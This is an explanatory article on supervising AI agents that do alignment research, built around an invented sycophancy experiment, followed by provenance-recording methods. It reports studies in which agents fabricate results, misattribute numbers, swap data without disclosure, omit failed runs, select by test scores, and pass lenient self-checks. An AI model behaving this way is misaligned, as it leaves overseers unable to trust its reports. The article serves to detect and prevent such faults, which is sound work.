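# Overseeing AI agents that carry out alignment research experiments

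## What agents do in an alignment experiment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers pick a fault in a model's behaviour, change the model's training, and measure whether the fault has shrunk. Until recently people did all of this themselves, but AI agents now do much of it. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools, such as running code, without a person directing each step. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a team of these agents at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A person still has to decide whether to believe the results, usually from a report with a number in it and without having watched the work. Overseeing this research is largely about deciding which records, and which checks on them, would let a careful reader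 rely on that number.

Sycophancy is a convenient fault to study because a test for it is easy to build. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a model aligns its answer with what the user believes, or seems to believe, even when the belief is illogical or false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes one version of the test. The experimenters first ask the model a multiple-choice science question on its own. Then they ask it again with an invented biography of the user (a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, say) and a line in which the user favours answer (A). If the model drops its first answer and moves to (A), that counts as sycophancy. The experimenters need the first answer for comparison because a model that is bad at mathematics will sometimes choose the user's wrong answer without any social pressure.

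Over a few hundred questions this gives a percentage, which can be defined so that either a higher or a lower score is better. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) subtracts the share of questions on which the model picks the user's answer from one, so higher is better. A score of 70% then means that the model picked the user's answer on 30% of the questions.

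### From a hypothesis to a reported number

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten faults of this kind. Their work on sycophancy covers an experiment from start to finish. People chose the fault, the tests and the model to repair (Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model), and agents did nearly all the remaining work.

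Four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey that describes each method in enough detail for someone to repeat it. Five more agents read the survey and propose methods of their own. In one proposal for sycophancy, the agent hypothesizes that ordinary training rewards a model for agreeing but not for holding a position, so the model gives way when a user pushes back. The agent therefore plans to take the small model's answers, add a stock challenge ("Are you sure?"), and have the model write two continuations, one that stands by the answer and one that concedes.

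Next the agent writes the training program, using a standard technique called direct preference optimization. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which falls when the steadfast reply gains probability relative to the conceding one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Merely swapping the two labels would make the same program teach the model to cave, and the error wouldn't show in the prose description of the method.

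The program then trains the model for about half an hour on one data-centre chip. A run is one execution of an experiment with a fixed code version, data, settings and random seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, which determines things like the order of the training examples. A new seed gives a slightly different model, and so a slightly different score, even if nothing else changes. When Chen and colleagues tested ideas from human researchers for comparison, they trained the model three times for each idea, using a different seed each time.

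Scoring needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a fixed rule for grading the replies. The rule may be to check for the correct letter on a multiple-choice question, or to have another AI model grade the reply. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. With 200 questions, each one is worth half a percentage point, and chance in which questions were chosen would typically shift a score near 70% by about three points in either direction.

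The agents see their scores and try again many times. After enough attempts, the best-scoring methods may suit those particular questions more than they fix the fault. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test, which uses data that they keep from whoever is developing the method and use only to measure the finished method. For sycophancy, the held-out test was a different dataset, with false assumptions built into the questions and several turns of pushback.

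A score also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the same model's score before training. Chen and colleagues express the difference as the share of the remaining gap that a method closes: (score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline). They also check whether the model has become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The write-up is the last stage, but in this set-up the agents write much of it before training. An agent describes its method and reasoning without any results, and the system freezes that text under an identifier that nobody can alter, so that no one can adjust the reasoning to fit the outcome. A common tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Researchers can hash any artifact, meaning any stored product of the research, such as code, a dataset, model weights, a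 log, a table or a draft.

### Where people still decide

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to measure how typical this division of labour is. It divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and rates the tasks within them from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

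Anthropic has since applied a version of this scale to itself. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. Yang (2026) adds in the Chinese-language article *Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work* that the share was below 1% in February and that none of the measured work had reached full autonomy by August.

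OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by the same six phases. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and do well at monitoring training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

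Whether people need to supply the ideas is less clear. Chen and colleagues launched 30 searches that each started from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, found that people still play a pivotal role at the idea stage. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues gave their agents a fixed score to raise, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to create benchmarks, which requires somebody to decide first what is worth measuring.

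### An invented example: 70% to 78%

This example is invented, but the events in it are ordinary. A team of agents tries to make a small model less sycophantic. The agents make 150 runs and score each one on 200 questions. The untrained model scores 70%, meaning it sticks to the truth on 140 of the questions. Midway through, an agent rewrites the scoring script. The agents also delete most of the failed runs, and at the end they report a score of 78%.

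The gain is 16 questions. The report could also express it as eight percentage points or, using Chen and colleagues' measure, as 27% of the 30-point gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A reader deciding whether to believe the 78% has three questions to answer, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others.

Anyone with the complete files could determine whether the agents did the work that the report describes, including whether a run with the code, data and seed it names produced 78%. This wouldn't require any knowledge of sycophancy, but outsiders seldom have the complete files. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

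Even perfect records of an experiment would not show whether its score measures sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes a confound in SycEval, a published benchmark that compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised afterwards. On mathematics questions, SycEval had shown 61.75% sycophancy for early objections and 56.52% for late ones, and its developers attributed the gap to timing. But at the two mildest of its four levels of pressure, only the early objection named a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. When early and late objections were matched on whether they named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions.

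The SycEval figures can be accurate and still mix two effects under one name. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* adds that a model may conform because it was unsure of its answer to begin with. In the invented example, the most obvious worry is that the script was rewritten. If the 70% came from the old version and the 78% from the new one, the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

A conclusion can claim more than the results support. "This method reduces sycophancy" is a larger claim than "this run scored 78%", and the 78% may be the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their own top score is biased upwards because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also checked for side effects, disqualifying any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. All ten of the methods they reported passed, yet scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions,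 fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With samples of this size, a drop fails the check only if it exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say that passing the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

### Why ordinary supervision strains

A supervisor of human researchers usually settles such questions by watching the work develop over months, learning who is careful, and asking a student in passing why last week's result looks odd, rather than by going through files. A supervisor of agent teams loses most of these opportunities, and agents do make mistakes.

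The most obvious problem is the volume of output. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes teams of four to six Claude agents at the organisation that produced roughly 200 submissions in about 16 hours, or about one every five minutes, each with a hypothesis and a result. A supervisor who spent half an hour on each submission would need about 100 hours to review less than a day's output. Large companies face the same problem. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review is already the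 bottleneck.

More reading time would be of limited help, because the text gets harder to read as the work goes on. In the Arcadia Impact team's experience, the agents' language always drifts into private shorthand. For example, the title of one submission from late in a search included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

People who know a task well can still misjudge how a search went. One Arcadia Impact researcher who knew the task closely reviewed a finished search and reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. During the search, however, the team had also branched off copies of the agents' conversations and asked the copies what they were trying to do. The answers showed that one agent had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. In another case, a researcher dismissed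 an entire search that contained stretches of real work. The team suspects that a person with a hunch about how a search went will ask an AI to look through the logs for evidence of that hunch.

The supervisor also can't count on being able to ask the agent that did the work. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, each attempt is a fresh session, and the agent keeps only what a memory file holds from its earlier attempts. *Athanor* (2026), which presents a system for training research that runs for days, concludes that the state of the research has to be stored outside the agent, with each result linked to the recipe that produced it. Without such links, a supervisor has only the files that the agents happened to keep, and in the invented example they kept few records of the failures.

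## Errors found so far in research done by agents

Several teams have reviewed the papers, code and logs that research agents produce, and most of the errors they found fall into six categories. To show a supervisor who has only these files what to look for, the table gives an example of each category from the invented sycophancy experiment, in which the agents reported a rise from 70% to 78%.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
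|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The agent reports a result that no run produced. | Training crashes, and the agent writes 78% anyway. |
| Misattribution | The agent reports a real value as the result of the wrong run, metric, model or condition. | A run did score 78%, but it used a different training method. |
| Description that does not match the code | The program did something other than what the agent describes. | The agent describes training on pairs of replies, but the program used only the steadfast ones. |
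| Undisclosed change of data | The agent swaps or cuts the data without telling the reader. | To save time, the agent scores the model on 50 of the 200 questions. |
| Omission | The agent leaves out work that would change how a reader takes the result. | The agent never mentions the other 149 runs. |
| Unsupported conclusion | The numbers are right, but the claim goes further than they do. | From one small model, the agent concludes that the method works on language models in general. |

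A check that catches one of these errors can miss another. Searching the files for a reported score of 78% would expose a fabricated score but not a misattributed one, because the misattributed score is in the files under another run's name. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in agent-written papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were misattributed. An omission leaves no wrong number to find, and judging whether a conclusion goes too far takes someone who knows the subject.

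Some cases could be classed as either fabrication or an undisclosed change of data. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave an agent running on Claude a file of machine-sensor readings that contained nine column headings and no rows. The agent reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that appear nowhere in the file. Fabrication is the better label because no run on the real file could have produced this result, though a program may well have computed the temperature from made-up rows. Neither label depends on whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

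### Into the Unknown

The most detailed figures come from an October 2026 test that uses real unanswered questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. The fifteen problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. There was no answer key to grade against, so each scientist set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. (An AI model drafted the detailed wording, and the scientists made 112 edits.)

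Nine agents each worked on all fifteen problems, producing 135 papers with code and logs. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet and had no time limit. It was also given the conditions in advance, including the rule that every number in its own paper had to trace to a log entry. When an agent stopped, the system relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

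Each paper then had to clear three gates. The integrity gate checked whether the paper described the work accurately, for example whether its numbers matched the logs. The completeness gate checked whether the agent had handed over everything the task required. The sufficiency gate was the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up. Each gate consisted of many small questions. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, answered each question four times, and the paper passed a question only if at least three answers were favourable. A paper cleared a gate only if it passed every question, and it counted as valid only if it cleared all three gates.

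No paper was valid. On integrity, 114 of the 135 failed. Only one paper was complete, and none met the scientist's standard. The agents were far apart on integrity, though:

| Agent | Papers clearing the integrity gate (of 15) | Papers with *p* of at least 0.9 (of 15) | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
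| Claude-Fable-5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The strict rule partly explains this. If a gate had 20 independent questions and an agent got each one right 95% of the time, only about 36% of its papers would pass. But lowering the pass mark to 90% helps only the three agents that already had some papers pass. The other six failed between a third and almost half of the integrity questions, which is too many for a strict pass mark to explain.

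The most common fault in the failing papers was a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), followed by numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had never done (68). Many papers had several of these faults. Less often, agents used held-out data while developing their methods (23) or drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21). In two papers, the agent had typed results directly into the code and presented them as computed.

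A false claim can start as a mistake that the agent fails to notice. Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the list of runs in the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent kept trusting the program in its later reviews. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found checking as lenient as this in 58 of them. They also found no meaningful difference in quality between an agent's longer and shorter runs.

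In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent failed to supply adequate records, such as a plan dated before the evaluation, a training log for each seed, or an account of what it had tried. Readers would have had trouble checking even the accurate papers.

The 84% failure rate on integrity comes from the AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, which graded its own papers as well as the other agents'. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with scientists who read some of the papers, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. But the team asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and quality, not about whether the numbers matched the logs, so the comparison is weak evidence for the integrity verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried a second AI judge on 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the first. The ranking of the agents is probably more reliable than the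 exact rates.

### The studies of 2025

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The ten tasks came from a set of 201 collected from machine-learning workshops, but the study used the full set only to test ideas and proposals. Later papers often cite the study for the claim that coding agents fabricate or invalidate their results about 80% of the time. With only ten tasks, the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

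The fabrication typically began when the agent's program crashed or needed software that the agent could not get to work. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent generated simulated results and carried on, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers were implausible. One reviewer pointed out that the paper gave a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score close to 0.5. The AI judge, which could also read the code and logs, caught more cases.

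Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. The system has to build a classifier that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. To find out whether the systems used the test answers, they secretly made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A method that didn't use the answers could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a score well above that would be suspicious.

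The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory sometimes replaced the test data, though neither peeked at it. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score three times and 97% once after substituting a smaller sample or data it had made itself, and it did not always mention this in the paper. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither.

The researchers also looked at how each system chooses which experiment to take forward. They ranked sets of five finished experiments by their scores on the training data and on validation data (a separate set for comparing methods during development). Then they reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment with the original scores, but picked it 49% of the time with the reversed ones. For Agent Laboratory,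 the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Selecting experiments by their test scores can inflate the published result even if every number in the paper is accurate.

Other choices looked more arbitrary than self-serving. When asked to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory chose the first four in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 tended to pick easy benchmarks, but only when the list included the best previous score on each.

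Faults like these are hard to detect from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues had an AI model look for them in finished projects, some of which contained faults the researchers had planted. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Chen (2025) reports the most extreme result of that year in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reflect on and criticise its work, claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but Chen could verify none of them. Verifying a task meant looking up its run in an experiment-logging program and confirming that it had finished and left the required files. Chen then added two automatic checks, one of the success criteria before each run and one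 of the logged evidence afterwards. With both in place, seven tasks passed and the first check blocked the eighth.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the original agent was free not to log its work, and a missing record doesn't prove that the work never happened. The experiment is decent evidence that an agent will claim success without leaving proof, but much weaker evidence that its claims were false. The tasks also took only two to eight minutes each, Chen ran each system once, and two tables in the paper give different counts, five and six, of the tasks verified by a version with only the later check.

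### What newer models have changed

The models in those 2025 studies are now well out of date. *Into the Unknown* shows most clearly what has changed since, because it gave successive versions of a model the same problems and the same judge. None of Claude-Opus-5's papers passed the integrity gate, while four of Claude-Opus-5.5's did. For OpenAI's models, the number rose from six (GPT-5.6-Sol) to eleven (GPT-6-Astra). Progress has not been steady, however, as Claude-Opus-5 passed fewer integrity questions than the older Claude-Opus-4.8.

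The mix of errors also seems to have shifted. Made-up results were the main problem in *MLR-Bench*, whereas the typical failing paper in *Into the Unknown* reports on real experiments but gets them wrong. The shift is only partial, given the 68 papers that claim work that was never done.

Models still make up data when the data they need are missing. Yang and colleagues built 33 scenarios in which the honest course is to stop and explain that the task cannot be done, and ran seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 on each. People, not AI judges, labelled the 231 results. They found outright misconduct in 36 (15.6%), or 34.2% if work that was merely unsound is included. Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed one of the 33 scenarios and Kimi 2.5 Pro failed twelve. No model peeked at test data or reported only the flattering metrics. Whenever data were missing, all seven models made some up, and they differed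 only in whether they disclosed it.

When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the agent to complete its task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the agents made up data as often as before. Removing that pressure may therefore give a supervisor more candid reports without reducing fabrication. The 15.6% figure is not a rate for ordinary research, because every scenario was designed as a trap.

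### Agents that gave up their best claims

Close reviews of the logs have not always found misconduct. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

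The team read the agents' raw output and code for signs of reward hacking, which is raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They found no significant cases. The agents started with attractive claims but tended to drop them when the evidence went against them. Late in the personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the main claim of its draft. In the other project, a replication seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

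Each main agent could hand work to subordinate agents, and on five occasions a subordinate invented or misrepresented a result. The main agents had instructions to double-check subordinates' work, and they caught all five cases before the final draft.

Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers mostly objected to unsupported conclusions. In the data-detection project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A reviewer of the personas paper thought its results came from choices made after the fact.

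Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also defined reward hacking narrowly, counting only papers that deceived the verifier into giving an unsupported result a high score. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result came close to reward hacking.

Claude Opus 4.8 is also the model that failed the integrity gate on all fifteen of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. Both findings can be right, because an agent can be willing to report bad news and still get many details wrong. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that had been hidden or distorted to make a better story, while a paper in *Into the Unknown* fails if its description and its code disagree for any reason, including carelessness. The case studies also included more checking, through a standing instruction to verify subordinates'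 work and repeated rounds of AI review.

### What the rates mean for alignment research

Few of these tasks are alignment research. The personas question, which comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is close to alignment research. Most of the ten experimental tasks in *MLR-Bench* fall under "trustworthy AI", and one of them is about alignment between people and AI. The rest of the evidence is about plasma, molecules, pumps and puzzles, so its percentages may not hold for alignment work.

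The kinds of error found so far will probably carry over to alignment research better than their rates, which could be higher or lower. In *MLR-Bench*, agents usually fabricated results after a program failed to run. An experiment like the sycophancy one, with a standard training method, half-hour runs and a fixed score, should break down less often. But 150 attempts at one score could produce a good result by luck, and agents can more easily draw unsupported conclusions while researchers still disagree about what the score measures.

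An AI judge produced the 84% in *Into the Unknown*, while human judges produced the 15.6% in *SciIntegrity-Bench* and the clean verdict in the two case studies. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the judges alone, but the difference in judges is a reason to treat the 84% with care.

Human researchers make mistakes too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program called statcheck recalculated roughly 250,000 p-values (a standard measure of statistical significance) from the other statistics in psychology papers. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency. The integrity gate also fails a paper for a single error, so half is a better comparison for the 84% than the near-zero rate people might assume for human work. But statcheck tests only whether the numbers in a paper agree with each other. The integrity gate also compares them with the code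 and logs, which journals rarely have for human research, so human papers might do considerably worse on the same test.

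## Recording how a result was produced

Readers can compare a paper with its code and logs only if someone has kept them and readers can tell which log belongs to which number. A provenance record makes this connection by listing the inputs, steps and actors that produced an artifact. For a hypothetical score of 78%, the record would list the trained model that answered the questions, the data and seed used to train it, the version of the scoring script, and the agent that started the run.

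In a widely used definition, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities "involved in producing, influencing, or delivering" a piece of data. The word "influencing" matters for research by agents because an agent may choose its next method based on a score it has seen. That score is then part of the method's history, even if no program copied it anywhere.

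Research teams usually keep other records that people can mistake for provenance. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates several of them by the question each can be used to answer. A log lists events in order. It may show that the scoring script changed at 14:10 and that a score of 78% appeared at 16:30, without showing whether the scoring run used the changed script. Version control software such as Git stores successive versions of a file and shows which lines changed, but not which version somebody ran. An experiment tracker stores the settings and scores of each run. It would connect the 78% to a run and a seed, but usually not to the sentence in the report that cites it.

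Provenance covers what the agent changed, when, and from which earlier version. The agent's explanation of why it made the change, such as "I rewrote the script to make it faster", is separate.

A container packages a program with the software it needs, but Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that it doesn't identify the training data, the model weights, the seed or the decisions made along the way. The software still matters. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its output) whose listed software would install. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable software libraries were the largest cause of failure.

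### The graph behind the 78%

PROV, the W3C's model, describes the past as a graph whose nodes are entities, activities and agents. Entities are things with some fixed aspects, such as files or datasets. Activities take place over a period of time and use or produce entities. Agents are anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for what happened. They can be people, companies or programs, so "responsible party" is a clearer name for them where AI agents are also involved.

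Seven core relations connect the points:

| PROV relation | What it connects | In the invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The scoring run produced the file containing 78%. |
| used | An activity to an entity it drew on | The scoring run used the trained model, the 200 questions and version 2 of the scoring script. |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | The scoring run depended on the training run. |
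| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier one that shaped it | Version 2 of the script grew out of version 1. |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity to a responsible party | Version 2 is the work of one research agent. |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to a responsible party | The same agent launched the training run. |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One responsible party to another | The agent worked for the research team. |

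A reader starts at the 78% and follows the links backwards from the score file to the scoring run, and from there to the trained model, the questions and version 2 of the script. The trained model links back to a training run, which used the original model, a set of training examples, a training program and a settings file with the seed. Starting from the 70%, the reader reaches a scoring run that used the original model, the same questions and version 1 of the script. The reader can see without reading any code that the two scores came from different versions of the script, which is the worry about the invented result.

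The change is visible only because the two versions are separate entities. PROV allows this because it defines an entity by its fixed aspects. In Moreau and Missier's example of a drive from Boston to Cambridge, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities. If the record contained only the file name "score.py", both paths would lead to the same point and the record would not show the change. Identifying each version by its hash prevents this.

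The other 149 runs do not appear on either path because the winning run used nothing they produced. Readers can find them only if the record lists the choice of the best run as a separate activity that used all 150 scores.

Some links also require judgement. Moreau and Missier describe a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while producing the picture, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from it. Similarly, a scoring program may open a settings file and ignore the contents. An output can derive from an input only if something used the input and then produced the output, but that sequence isn't enough to establish derivation. PROV has no rule for deciding whether the input really influenced the output, so a person or a program has to assert it and may be wrong.

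### Packing the record with the files

Someone outside the team needs the graph and the files together. RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) is a format for packaging both in an ordinary folder. Adding a text file called ro-crate-metadata.json turns the folder into a crate. The file contains a flat list of descriptions, each with an identifier that the others can refer to. One describes the folder as a whole, and others describe the files inside it or things that aren't files, such as the organisation that published the data.

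*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extends the format to describe computations. Each execution of a program gets an entry with its start and end times. For the invented scoring run, the entry would list the scoring script as the instrument, the model and questions as inputs, and the score file as the result. The entry can also name whoever performed the action, but that field is meant for a person or an organisation, so an AI agent fits awkwardly.

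The extension has three levels of detail. The most detailed describes every step inside a planned workflow, the middle level treats the workflow as a single unit, and the simplest needs no workflow. Leo and colleagues illustrate the simplest level with a user who runs one command to extract ten lines from a file and another to sort them. The intermediate file links the two commands, although nobody wrote down a plan. The simplest level suits agents best because they choose each step as they go.

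If there is a plan, it is still worth keeping. Leo and colleagues distinguish prospective provenance (the plan) from retrospective provenance (what ran). Under RO-Crate's *Provenance Run Crate*, the specification for the most detailed level, users can mark a step as failed but are told to leave out the action for a step that the workflow skipped. Missing work can therefore be found only by comparing the recorded actions with the plan. That comparison would have revealed the four runs that Claude-Fable-5 never started in *Into the Unknown*.

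Scientists already use this format in conventional research. Leo and colleagues describe implementations in six workflow systems, including Galaxy, a web platform for computational biology, and they successfully reran an analysis of digital pathology images from its crate. They caution that a full rerun won't always be possible. Chadwick (2026) reports in *Announcing RO-Crate 1.3* that a June 2026 update mainly affects how computational workflows are described. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) applies the packaging idea to sessions with AI research assistants. It notes that readers can inspect the work if they can locate what it links to, but to reuse the computation they also need the inputs and the conditions under which it ran.

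### Decisions taken by a model

When an agent chooses the next step instead of following a fixed workflow, a record that scoring followed training doesn't explain why the agent scored that model and not another. Alnasir argues that the record of such a choice should include the model and its version, the exact input, the settings, any estimate of uncertainty, the rule that turned the output into a decision, and the resulting action. For the rewritten scoring script, this means keeping the edit and the agent's full prompt at the time, including any scores it had already seen.

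*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to include these choices. The developer first puts a one-line marker above the code of each tool. When the server that provides the tools starts up, it creates an entry for the agent. The marker then records each use of a tool as an activity with its inputs and outputs.

When a tool queries a language model, the request passes through a software wrapper that saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is). The system records the request as a separate activity, links the tool's activity to it with PROV's wasInformedBy relation, and attributes the response to the agent. A reader can then trace a decision back to the prompt or forward to everything it affected.

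Souza and colleagues developed the system around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics model then predicts the effects of different options for the next layer, another program scores the options, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision could damage many layers. The researchers show how to use the graph to answer five questions, including which prompt came before a surprising decision and where faulty data entered the process.

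They call this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they used a workflow that imitated the real one. They did not measure how often the graph leads a user to the true source of an error. The software stored only the agent's name and identifier, although the data model has room for more, such as the version of each tool. A name like "GPT-4o" can cover several releases that behave differently, so such a name doesn't fully meet Alnasir's requirement to record the version.

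Even so, Ding and colleagues judged provenance graphs stronger for verification than experiment tracking or version histories for data, because a graph can help to locate where two runs diverged and trace a result to a particular prompt.

### A claim's origin and its support

An agent can write a sentence about an experiment that the experiment doesn't support. PROV can record that the sentence came from a draft, but none of its core relations specifically means that a measurement is evidence for a sentence. In August 2026, Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory proposed an event record with separate links for a sentence's origin and its supporting evidence.

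In the record, an individual is any item under inspection, such as a program, a dataset, a draft or a single claim. Each has an identifier and usually a hash. An operator is an event that creates new individuals from old ones, such as revising a draft, or acts on an existing one. The resulting network of parents and children is the lineage. A fitness record is a verdict on one individual, such as a benchmark score for a program or "unsupported" for a claim, and includes the version of whatever reached the verdict. If a person intervenes, a steering command records the instruction and, once the instruction takes effect, links it to the operator that changed the run.

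Yin and colleagues work through a case in which an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The log and the draft each enter the record as individuals. An operator extracts the sentence from the draft, which makes the draft the parent of the claim. The claim points to the specific row and value in the log as its evidence. A checking program then compares the numbers and adds a fitness record with the verdict "unsupported", the reason, and both values. A reviewer can find the failed claims without reading every model call.

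The 4.2-point claim came from the draft, but it would need support from the log, and there is none. A claim can also be supported by a run it didn't come from. Suppose an agent's training run crashes, the agent writes 78% anyway, and a later run happens to score exactly 78%. The later run supports the number, but the agent still made it up, and only the order of events in the lineage would show this.

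In the invented experiment, checking the arithmetic would not be enough to verify the claim "sycophancy improved by eight points." The claim would link to the two score files, and a program would confirm that 78 minus 70 is 8. The comparison also requires that the same scoring script produced both scores. The proposal records the evaluator version with each score, so a second rule could reject a comparison across versions, but somebody has to think of that rule and write it.

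The record is an append-only log, so whoever runs it can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. Corrections are added as new entries, and the old claims stay in place. The log also records what is added to or removed from any selected set, such as the agents' list of best methods, so discarded results remain visible. If a company withholds a confidential file, the file's entry stays in the log so that reviewers can tell the evidence is private rather than missing.

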